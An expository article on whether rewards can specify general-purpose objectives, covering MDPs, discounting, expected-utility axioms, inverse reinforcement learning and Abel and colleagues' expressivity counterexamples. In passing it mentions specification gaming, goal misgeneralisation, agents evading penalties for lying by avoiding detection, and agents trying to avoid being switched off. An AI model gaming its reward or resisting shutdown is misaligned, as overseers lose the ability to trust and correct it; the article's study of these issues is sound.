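# Can rewards specify general-purpose objectives for agents? The old assumption and its decision-theoretic replacement

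## What does it mean for a reward to specify an objective?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by acting. An agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a chess program, the controller of a robot arm or a language model writing replies. After a choice, the agent receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the sum of these numbers. The reward is the only information in the set-up about what the agent ought to achieve. The field therefore assumes that rewards can express whatever people want from an agent. Researchers worked for decades without a proof of this. Since 2019, some have used decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to find out which goals rewards can express.

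### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot at a depot has a parcel for a customer. It can go through an alley, which is short but bumpy, or through a park, which takes longer. The alley takes two time steps. The first drains some battery, for a reward of −1. The second brings the robot to the customer's door, where the parcel has an 80% chance of being intact, for a reward of 10, and a 20% chance of being broken, for a reward of 0. The park takes three time steps, with rewards of −1, −1 and then a certain 10.

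This world is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the depot, the alley, two places in the park, the door), actions (which way to go), transition probabilities (the 80% and the 20%), a reward for each step, and a discount factor. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state or after each history. "Always take the park" and "toss a coin at the depot" are both policies.

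The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks value for every step of delay. The return of a course of events is the sum of its rewards after this shrinking:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, the park has a return of −1 − 0.95 + 0.9025 × 10 = 7.075. The alley has a return of −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 if the parcel survives and −1 if it breaks. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.6. That weighted average is the expected return, the quantity that reinforcement learning algorithms try to maximise, and on this count the robot should take the park. Other discount factors lead to other verdicts:

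| Discount factor | Alley, expected return | Park, return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 6.6 | 7.075 |

The rewards are the same in every row, but the better route changes with the discount factor, so the discount factor is as much a part of the objective as the rewards are. Discounting can also make an infinite total finite, which lets an algorithm compare it with other returns. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite total without discounting, but at γ = 0.95 its return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

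The "Markov" in the name is a condition on the state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the state as a bundle of information that suffices to predict the next reward and the next state, so that nothing further back matters. A Markov reward, accordingly, depends only on the current state and action. (Where chance decides the outcome, one takes the average: going on from the alley has an expected reward of 8.)

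Suppose the customer will pay only if the robot has stopped at the post office on the way. When the robot is at the door, its location doesn't show whether it made that stop. State augmentation means adding a summary of the past to the state, here a yes-or-no entry for the post office visit. With that entry, the history-dependent reward becomes a Markov reward.

Programs that learned to play Atari games used the last four screens as the state, because a single screen does not show which way the ball is moving. *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022), a set of course notes, records this example from David Silver's lectures. Using the entire history as the state would make every reward trivially Markov, but the agent would never meet the same state twice and would have little to learn from.

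### Sutton's sentence

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated the assumption on a web page in 2004. His claim covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Every goal, in his view, can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, a single number, and the claim is called the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to Sutton's page, his textbook with Andrew Barto, and a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit it to Sutton and Littman.

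Most of the phrases in the hypothesis have a definite meaning. "Expected value" means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. "Cumulative sum" means that the reward at each step is added to the rewards at the others. "Scalar" means that competing goals, such as speed and care with the parcel, must be measured on one scale. Only "well thought of" is vague, and no one can prove or refute the hypothesis until someone defines that phrase.

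Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan read the old assumption as a way to organise thinking about goals, and nobody originally meant to prove it. They add that researchers now often treat it as a presupposition of the whole field, much as computer scientists treat the Church–Turing thesis (the claim that a simple abstract machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation). Its early support came mostly from examples. It is still standard teaching, and *Reward* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), a lecture for a course at Edinburgh, presents it near the start.

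### Preferences and lotteries

To test whether rewards can express every goal, we need a way to describe goals without mentioning rewards. Decision theorists use a preference relation, which ranks every pair of options and allows ties. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that the two are equally good.

For an agent that acts over time, Bowling and colleagues define preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They leave the environment out of the definition. A customer can prefer a parcel that comes by the park to one that comes by the alley even if the town has no park. The town only limits which histories the robot can produce.

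The robot cannot be sure which history will follow from its choices, so the ranking must also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, taking the alley is a lottery between an intact parcel and a broken one. We write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in the 1940s, put four conditions on a preference relation. These conditions, called the expected utility axioms, must hold for all lotteries A, B and C.

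- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not. Bowling and colleagues keep these apart with the case of someone equally happy with an apple or a banana, who does have a view, and someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Take two identically weighted coins. Both pay out chocolate on tails; on heads one pays an apple and the other a banana. Whoever prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the weighting.
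- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some p from 0 to 1 makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. However good A is and however bad C, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as the option in the middle.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to every outcome, such that A ≿ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The direction from utility to axioms is easy, because averages of numbers satisfy all four axioms. The other direction is surprising, because it means that a person who has never thought in numbers, but whose preferences satisfy the axioms, chooses as though maximising the average of some number.

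To see where the number comes from, suppose a parcel can arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost, and the customer prefers these outcomes in that order. We set u(today) = 1 and u(lost) = 0. To find u(tomorrow), we ask the customer what chance of getting the parcel today, if it would otherwise be lost, is exactly as good as getting it tomorrow for certain. Continuity guarantees that there is an answer. If the answer is 70%, then u(tomorrow) = 0.7.

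We can use this number to work out choices that the customer has never considered. Suppose courier X offers an even chance of today or tomorrow, and courier Y offers an 80% chance of today and a 20% chance of loss. By independence, we can replace "tomorrow" in X's offer with the lottery that the customer finds equally good, a 70% chance of today and a 30% chance of loss. X's offer then amounts to a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of getting the parcel today, and otherwise losing it. Y offers only a 0.8 chance of getting it today, so the customer should choose X. Every lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

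The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 20 and subtract 5, today scores 15, tomorrow 9 and loss −5. The 70% lottery still matches tomorrow, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × (−5) = 9. This is a positive affine transformation, v = au + b with a > 0, and the theorem determines utilities only up to such transformations. Other changes misrepresent the customer's preferences, even if they keep the outcomes in order. For example, squaring 1, 0.7 and 0 gives 1, 0.49 and 0, so the lottery now scores 0.7 and tomorrow 0.49, though the customer was indifferent between them. Positive affine transformations preserve the ratios between differences in utility, so on either scale the step from tomorrow to today is three sevenths of the step from loss to tomorrow. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, two people's utilities do not come with a common scale.

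### From a utility to a reward

The theorem assigns a utility to a whole history, but an agent receives reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues therefore define the reward at each step as the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history if the empty history has utility zero, so under their reading the four axioms already guarantee a reward of some kind. However, this reward can depend on everything that has happened since the start, and a Markov reward requires one more condition on how preferences treat time.

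They also define "well thought of" precisely, and so define what it means for a reward to specify an objective. In a given environment, each policy leads to a lottery over histories, so a preference relation over lotteries also ranks policies. (For tasks without an end, they compare two policies at increasingly long horizons and check which one stays ahead beyond some horizon.) A reward and a discount rule express the preference relation when ranking policies by expected return gives exactly the same order.

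This requires more than identifying the best policy. A designer who wants the robot to take the park could get that result by giving a reward of 1 for entering the park and 0 for everything else. But when the park is closed, this reward ranks delivering through the alley the same as staying at the depot all afternoon. That is acceptable if only the best choice in one fixed town matters, and researchers do study such weaker interpretations. They are a poor fit for an agent that must handle conditions its designer did not foresee.

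### A game and a person

A task-specific objective covers one job, such as "win this game of chess", which has three possible outcomes. Once the values of a win and a loss are fixed, only the value of a draw is left to choose. The usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1 make a draw exactly as good as an even bet on winning or losing. This is a substantive preference, and it is sometimes wrong. For example, a player who needs only a draw in the last round to win the tournament would value a draw as much as a win.

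For a general-purpose objective, such as acting well for a person in every situation that may come up, the outcomes are entire histories. Even with only ten possible observation-action pairs at each step, there would be 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and a preference relation has to rank all of them and every lottery over them. A Markov reward with a fixed discount factor would specify such a ranking with eleven numbers, one reward for each pair plus the discount factor. This compactness is a large part of the appeal of rewards, but it is also a reason to be suspicious of them, since most rankings of 10²⁰ histories can't be described with so few numbers.

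In a passage quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Sutton and Silver acknowledge that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the face of it, give a general-purpose AI that users can steer towards whatever behaviour they want. They argue that a single reward and user control may still be compatible, and they sketch a system that adapts the reward to suit the user. But the same question about which preferences can be expressed then applies to whatever determines those changes.

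### Existence, search and pursuit

People who doubt that rewards can capture what humans want may have any of three problems in mind.

One question is whether any reward exists that expresses the goal. Abel, Precup and colleagues imagine Alice, a designer with a task in mind, and Bob, an agent who learns only from the signal that Alice sends him. The researchers ask whether there is always a reward function that conveys her task to him. This question has a mathematical answer once we define what a task is and what the reward may depend on, and the answer doesn't depend on how clever Alice or Bob is.

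Another question is search, or whether people can find the reward and install it. Littman's lecture, in Bochman's account, gives the example of air conditioning in a car. Fuel is easy to price, but comfort is hard to quantify and varies between passengers. Even a simple goal, such as reaching an exit, can be rewarded in different ways. A reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before it gives the agent no reason to hurry unless there is a discount factor. A reward of −1 for every step does, but causes trouble if the agent may get stuck and never arrive. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* distinguishes defining the task from a second use of rewards, which is to guide the agent along the way so that it learns faster. The two uses can conflict. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may do so and still lose the game.

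*We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives a sharper example. "Negative reward for lying" looks like a good idea and "negative reward for getting caught lying" looks like a bad one, but in practice they are the same, because the penalty applies only when somebody or something detects the lie. A penalty for lying exists as a mathematical function of everything that happened, but a programmer can only build a penalty for detected lies.

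The last question, pursuit, is whether an agent trained on the right reward comes to pursue the goal behind it. If every customer during training happened to live behind a green gate, the robot might learn to seek out green gates, and its rewards would have been the same either way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from specification gaming, in which the agent scores well on the reward as written but misses what the designer meant. *Reward Function Design* compares the two terms. Specification gaming usually indicates that the search for the right reward failed.

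Showing that a suitable reward exists solves neither of the other problems. But if no reward of the permitted form expresses a goal, searching for one will fail, and even an agent that maximises its reward perfectly will pursue something else. For this reason, and because the theorems are about existence, existence is the main subject from here on.

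## Why did researchers assume that rewards were general enough?

Even without a proof, researchers had reasons to believe that a suitable reward exists for every goal. Rewards had worked on the problems people had tried, and they kept the mathematics manageable. Researchers also had three valid mathematical arguments, but each proves something weaker than the assumption.

### Convenience and success

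Markov decision processes (MDPs) began as models of specific tasks. Richard Bellman's classic 1957 study arose "in connection with an equipment replacement problem", as Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. A factory deciding when to replace an ageing machine can price repairs, breakdowns and new machines in money. Money adds up over time, and the interest rate supplies a discount factor, so a discounted sum of costs is a natural objective. Pitis finds it unsurprising that nobody had derived the MDP from axioms as a general model of rational preference, because people had used it for one task at a time.

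Discounting also made theorems easier to prove. If every reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, rewards after the first hundred steps can change the return by at most 0.12, while the largest possible return is 20. An algorithm can therefore ignore the distant future and still come close to the right answer. But easier proofs don't give a customer using the agent a reason to care so little about what happens after step one hundred.

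The field's successes also seemed to support the assumption. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that reinforcement learning could express essentially every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer. But they also noted that Atari games come with a score and board games with a winner, while most real-world tasks come with no reward function. Success in games is therefore weak evidence about goals that nobody has a score for.

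Another argument was that rewards are the best way to describe a task. If a delivery robot gets 10 for an intact parcel and −1 for each step, that reward still makes sense when the robot moves to another town, whereas the instruction "turn left at the church" does not. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" and described this claim as a presupposition on which the entire field rests. The Gradient's 2018 explainer, *Learning from humans*, credits the phrase to an earlier paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Course slides from McGill University (2024) still label the claim a presupposition.

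When a reward can describe a task, it may well be the shortest description, but this doesn't show that a reward can describe every task. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, in which people trade off speed, distance from other cars and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. They could drive, but they did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. They suggested that the true reward might be "personal happiness", which is hard to write as a function of the states of a driving program.

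Abbeel and Ng's solution was to learn from an expert's demonstrations. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "has just collided" or "is in the middle lane", with unknown weights. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. If the totals match, the returns match too, whatever the weights are, so the algorithm can do as well as the expert without finding the true reward. They tested this on a 128 by 128 grid, with an expert that was optimal for a reward they had generated at random. The tests showed that the algorithm works when the expert has a reward of the assumed form, but couldn't show that human experts have such a reward.

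### Paying for the right answer

A short argument seems to show that rewards are general enough. For any deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, we can give the agent a reward of +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. In a task without an end, an agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ). No single reward is higher than 1, so no other behaviour can get a higher return. An agent that departs from the policy at step t gets −1 instead of 1 there, which lowers its return by at least 2γᵗ⁻¹. So in any environment, rewards can make any deterministic policy the best one.

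Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove the same result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* with rewards of 0 and −1. These rewards are safer when a task can end. Suppose the delivery robot's task ends at the door and the chosen policy is to take the alley. With rewards of 1 and −1, the alley earns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. If the park took five steps, the robot could enter it for −1, take four approved steps and collect about 2.52. It would choose the park because the longer route has more rewarded steps. With rewards of 0 and −1, the alley earns 0 and no route can earn more.

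Their version also covers policies that use chance, by giving a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes. Tossing a coin to choose between the alley and the park is then optimal, but the reward doesn't require it, because always taking the alley is also optimal.

The argument is correct, but it is useless as a way to specify a goal, because the designer must already know which actions are best. To write such a reward for chess, someone would have to know the right move in every position, and could then program those moves directly.

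A reward of +1 for entering the park also stops making sense when the world changes. With the original delivery rewards and γ = 0.95, the park's return was 7.075 and the alley's was 6.6. If the town repairs the alley and the chance of an intact parcel rises from 80% to 90%, the alley's return becomes −1 + 0.95 × 9 = 7.55, so the robot should switch to the alley. With the +1 reward, it would keep going through the park.

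Such a reward also ranks mistakes badly, because it counts departures from the prescribed policy and gives less weight to later ones, whatever the consequences. Suppose the policy prescribes crossing the park, the task has no end, and γ is again 0.95. A robot that takes the alley but otherwise acts as prescribed delivers the parcel and has a return of 20 − 2 = 18. A robot that crosses the park but throws the parcel into a pond one step from the door has a higher return, 20 − 2 × 0.9025 = 18.195, even though it fails to deliver the parcel.

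Leike and colleagues use an existence argument of this sort for a narrower purpose. They propose to learn a reward from a user's feedback and then train an agent on it. They hope this will prevent a whole class of faults, including harmful side effects and attempts to avoid being switched off. They argue that if at least one possible course of events is free of these faults, some reward makes fault-free behaviour optimal. Skalse and colleagues note that the reward in this proof may depend on history. This is a reasonable use of the argument, because it shows only that the project isn't impossible in principle. To find the reward, Leike and colleagues rely on a separate assumption that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.

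### Ng and Russell's theorem

Researchers commonly assumed that MDPs could represent complex preferences, including any that humans might have. Pitis writes that he knew of only one theoretical justification for this assumption, a theorem from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains an agent's behaviour. The theorem, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), describes all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

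Ng and Russell attach rewards to states and relabel the actions so that the policy takes action 1 in every state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state. Pₐ is a table of transition probabilities, whose row for a state gives the chance of moving to each state after action a, and P₁ is the same table for the policy's action. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged. The inverse (I − γP₁)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, which adds up the expected visits to every state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by R gives V, the policy's expected return from each starting state. The inequality requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high after the policy's action (P₁V) as after action a (PₐV).

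The proof in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when its action in each state maximises the current reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The current reward depends only on the state, so it is the same for every action and cancels when actions are compared. If rewards also depend on actions, the current reward has to be included, and *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) gives the condition for that case. The reward of +1 and −1 from the previous argument satisfies this more general condition, so it is one of many rewards that explain the same behaviour.

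To see how many there are, suppose the robot can move in one step between the customer's door, the depot and the middle of a busy road, and always heads for the door. Its return from any of the three places is the reward there plus the same future return from the door. The inequality therefore requires only that the door's reward be at least as high as the depot's and the road's. Rewards of 10 for the door, 0 for the depot and −100 for the road satisfy it. It still holds if the depot's and road's rewards are swapped, although they then imply that a robot that can't reach the door should wait in the road rather than at the depot. Rewards of zero everywhere satisfy the inequality for every policy in every environment, because they make all behaviour equally good.

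Ng and Russell knew about this problem and proposed rules for choosing among the solutions. As The Gradient explains, one rule favours rewards that create a large gap between the policy's action and the next best one, within a limit on the size of the rewards. Another favours small rewards, most of them zero. For the robot, these rules give the depot and the road the same reward. The rules are a sensible way to choose a simple explanation, but the robot's behaviour doesn't show which of its two alternatives is worse.

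One cannot even infer the discount factor from optimal behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that one can replace any discount factor between 0 and 1 with any other and adjust the rewards so that exactly the same policies are optimal. The proof keeps each state's value under optimal behaviour and sets the state's new reward to that value minus the new discount factor times the best expected value of the next state. The old values are then optimal for the new rewards and discount factor, so the best actions stay the same.

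The theorem therefore guarantees very little about suboptimal policies, which matter in practice because training passes through many of them and may never reach the best one. Pitis suggests that general-purpose preferences may be so complex that every intelligent agent, human or artificial, will always fall short of the optimum. The choice would then always be between imperfect policies, and he shows that a reward can identify the best policy correctly while ranking inferior ones in reverse.

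A designer can't always fix this by choosing more carefully among the rewards that the theorem allows. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two rooms and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent starts in either room with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always choose the first room, always choose the second, stay put, or switch rooms at every step. There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and Markov rewards can produce only half of them. For example, any reward that makes staying put the single best policy also makes switching the worst, so a designer who thinks staying put is best and switching is second best can't express that ranking with a Markov reward.

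### The appeal to expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem seems to offer a stronger justification for rewards, because it covers the whole ranking of options and not just the best one. It also represents preferences by an expected value, and reinforcement learning maximises an expected value.

However, the axioms do not mention time. They treat "the robot entered the alley" and "the robot entered the alley and then reached the door" as two separate outcomes and do not relate their values. We could assign any numbers to histories, and ranking lotteries by the average of these numbers would satisfy all four axioms. For example, we could assign 7 to every history with a prime number of steps and 0 to all the others. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a utility function is a discounted sum of rewards for individual steps.

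The four axioms alone do yield the reward that Bowling and colleagues define as a change in utility. If h is the history so far, t the next observation and action, and h·t the history with t added at the end, the reward for t is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, because the middle terms cancel. Over three steps, u(h₁) − u(h₀), u(h₂) − u(h₁) and u(h₃) − u(h₂) sum to u(h₃) − u(h₀), where h₀ is the empty history. The method uses no discount factor and works for any utility function.

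The difficulty is that r(t; h) depends on the history h. Suppose a town council sends the robot to survey twenty streets for potholes. Surveying a street earns a reward of 1 the first time and 0 after that, even if the robot sees and does the same things each time. No Markov reward can assign both numbers to the same observation and action. State augmentation solves the problem if the state includes a record of which streets the robot has surveyed, but twenty streets have 2²⁰ possible records, more than a million for each location of the robot. This is an easy case, since the order of the visits doesn't matter. For other preferences, the state would have to contain the entire history. Bowling and colleagues point out that in general an agent can't compute such a reward from its latest observation, and that even an outside observer with limited memory may be unable to.

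Like rewarding an agent for the right action, this construction turns a finished evaluation into rewards. Here the designer must already know the utility of every history, but the resulting reward reproduces the complete ranking, including which mistakes are worse than others.

Economists had already tried to derive a discounted sum by adding assumptions about time. Tjalling Koopmans gave the first such derivation in 1960. Pitis argues that this work does not carry over well to general-purpose agents, because it was mainly about streams of consumption or income and most of it assumed that outcomes were certain. Some of these theories also assume that the value of what happens in one period does not depend on what happens in the others. The pothole survey violates that assumption, since the second trip down Mill Lane is worthless only because the first took place.

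## Can a reward always pick out the behaviour a designer wants?

A designer can make any single deterministic policy optimal by rewarding every action it prescribes. But the designer may want to accept several policies equally, or to treat some failures as much worse than others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues showed that Markov rewards can't express some requests of this kind, including very simple ones. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning.

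In the thought experiment, Alice, the designer, may know every detail of the environment, while Bob, the agent, has to learn by acting in it. Alice can assign any number as the reward for each state and action, but she can't add anything to the states or change the discount factor, which counts as part of the environment. Her reward conveys the task if the expected returns from the start state meet all her requirements.

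### Three ways to state a task

Designers usually state a task by naming a goal. Abel and colleagues use a grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, with four columns, three rows, a wall, a goal square and a square on fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour on this grid. It doesn't determine whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever, which most designers would have a view about.

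Alice can therefore state a task in any of three forms. She can give a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable; a partial ordering of policies, with some great, some fine and some to be avoided; or a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. With trajectories, she can ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. A partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked. Returns are numbers and so rank every pair, but the reward must match only the rankings Alice gives.

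Abel and colleagues use two standards to judge whether a reward picks out a set of acceptable policies. The strict standard requires all acceptable policies to have the same optimal return and every other policy to have a lower one. The looser standard, which they call the range version, lets acceptable policies differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

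### Deliver once a day, in either order

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Suppose a robot's states are morning and afternoon, which alternate whatever the robot does. In each state it can deliver or recharge. Alice wants one delivery and one recharge per day, in either order. Of the four deterministic policies, she accepts DR (deliver in the morning, recharge in the afternoon) and RD. She rejects DD, which wears the robot out, and RR, which delivers nothing.

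With a discount factor of 0.9, all the mornings together carry a weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26, and all the afternoons carry 4.74. If m is the reward for a morning action and a the reward for an afternoon action, the returns are

V(DR) = 5.26 m(D) + 4.74 a(R)
V(RD) = 5.26 m(R) + 4.74 a(D)
V(DD) = 5.26 m(D) + 4.74 a(D)
V(RR) = 5.26 m(R) + 4.74 a(R).

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(DR) + V(RD) = V(DD) + V(RR) for every possible reward. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward can convey Alice's task, even under the looser standard. The same sum over a single day also rules out a reward that ranks the trajectories this way.

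The alternation of morning and afternoon simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. Abel and colleagues state that no other transition probabilities or discount factor would help, and one can prove this using only standard facts about optimal policies.

Suppose DR and RD are both optimal. In every state it reaches, an optimal policy takes an action that is best given optimal behaviour afterwards. So delivering and recharging are both best in the morning, and both are best in the afternoon. DD and RR are then optimal too, as is any policy that tosses a coin between the actions. (If a policy never reaches one of the states, changing its action there leaves its return the same, which again produces an unacceptable policy that is just as good.)

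Suppose only DR is optimal. By the policy improvement theorem, we can change the action any suboptimal policy takes in a single state so that the policy does at least as well from every state and better from some. The only policies that differ from RD in a single state are DD and RR, so one of these unacceptable policies is at least as good as RD. The same argument applies if only RD is optimal. If neither DR nor RD is optimal, an unacceptable policy is.

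Some tasks that fail the strict standard meet the looser one. If Alice rejects only RR, a reward of 1 for delivering and 0 for recharging gives returns of 10 for DD, 5.26 for DR, 4.74 for RD and 0 for RR. This meets the looser standard because DD, DR and RD all have higher returns than RR. No reward can meet the strict standard, which also requires those three to tie. DD and DR tie only if the two afternoon actions have equal rewards, and DD and RD tie only if the two morning actions do, so RR would tie with them as well.

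Similar tasks are easy to find. Abel and colleagues, in a plain-language account of the work, give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that. "Always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason. People often give instructions like these, so the counterexample is hard to dismiss as contrived.

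### Behaviour in places the robot never reaches

The other counterexample concerns states that the agent never visits. Suppose the depot has a cellar, and Alice wants a policy that keeps the robot upstairs but would make it climb out if it were ever in the cellar. She rejects a policy that is identical except that the robot would stay in the cellar. If the robot starts upstairs, both policies produce the same events and receive the same rewards, so no reward can separate them.

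Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories those policies produce. Under this assumption, policies with identical histories must be equally good, and Alice's request violates it. Abel and colleagues themselves point out that one of Pitis's axioms excludes preferences like Alice's.

Alice's wish is still reasonable, because she may suspect that the robot could end up in the cellar. If so, she should include that possibility in the model. With even a small chance of starting in the cellar, the two policies produce different events, and a reward for approved actions can distinguish them. This counterexample mostly shows the risk of using an incomplete model of the environment, and it is a much weaker objection to rewards than the delivery schedule.

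### Computing a reward, or finding that none exists

Designers who choose rewards by hand can make serious mistakes without noticing. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) quotes a study by Knox and colleagues of published rewards for autonomous driving. Under even the most cautious of those rewards, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as the study's estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds and still count as acceptable.

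Abel and colleagues offer an alternative for small environments, in which Alice states her task and an algorithm finds the reward. It starts by computing how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t).

For DR, this gives 5.26 for delivering in the morning, 4.74 for recharging in the afternoon and 0 for everything else. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Only the rewards are unknown, so each of Alice's demands becomes a linear equation or inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, can then find rewards that satisfy them all, if any exist.

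The program maximises a margin ε, subject to all acceptable policies having equal returns and every other policy falling short of that return by at least ε. The rewards need an upper limit, because otherwise multiplying them could increase the margin forever. If the largest margin is above zero, the rewards convey the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does. For the delivery schedule, DD and RR must each fall short of the acceptable return by at least ε, so together they fall short by at least 2ε. But their returns have the same sum as those of the two acceptable policies, so ε cannot be above zero.

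Comparing the acceptable policies with all the others would take too long. With twenty states and four actions, for example, there are 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with what Abel and colleagues call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this example, each policy has only sixty neighbours that differ from it in one state.

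The fringe suffices because of the policy improvement theorem. From any policy, one can reach an optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time without ever lowering the return. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a path to it from an acceptable policy would have to leave the acceptable set through the fringe. That fringe policy would then be at least as good as the acceptable one, which the program's constraints rule out. So the optimal policy is acceptable. A path to it from any unacceptable policy must enter the acceptable set through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy and therefore worse than every acceptable one.

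It also follows that it must be possible to turn any acceptable policy into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. This isn't possible for DR and RD, because every route between them goes through DD or RR, which aren't acceptable.

The algorithm takes polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Similar programs handle orderings of policies and trajectories. But the input can be huge. If the robot's actions in ten of the twenty states don't matter, Alice has to list at least 4¹⁰ acceptable policies, more than a million. She must also know the right behaviour in advance, as she must with a reward for approved actions.

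Finding a reward quickly also depends on allowing rewards to be any number. If every reward must be 0 or 1, the problem for orderings of policies becomes NP-hard, which means computer scientists know no fast method for it and doubt that one exists. The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. Each true-or-false variable in the puzzle becomes a pair of end states, and Alice's demands force exactly one of the pair to have reward 1. Each clause in the puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. To represent a clause, the proof uses an action that leads to three end states with equal probability. Requiring this action to beat a reward of 0 forces at least one of the three states to have reward 1.

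Alice may also want one reward for several environments. The algorithm can handle this by combining the inequalities from all of them, but even if a task is expressible in each environment, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. In Abel and colleagues' example, the agent should take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. In one building, action 1 means staying and action 2 means switching rooms, so the agent ends up in room 1. In the other building, the effects are reversed and it ends up in room 2. A reward for being in a room would have to favour room 1 in the first building and room 2 in the second, so no single reward of this kind works in both.

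Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit. Their example supports this only for rewards that depend on the state alone. If rewards can also depend on actions, Alice can reward action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2, which works in both buildings. They suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions, but give no example.

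### Random tasks and a small grid

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly generated tasks to see how common inexpressible tasks are. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and a task normally had two acceptable policies. For each data point, they drew 200 tasks and counted how many a Markov reward could express. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

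In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and most strikingly as the policies became more different from one another. That fits the theory, since policies far apart are less likely to be connected. More tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

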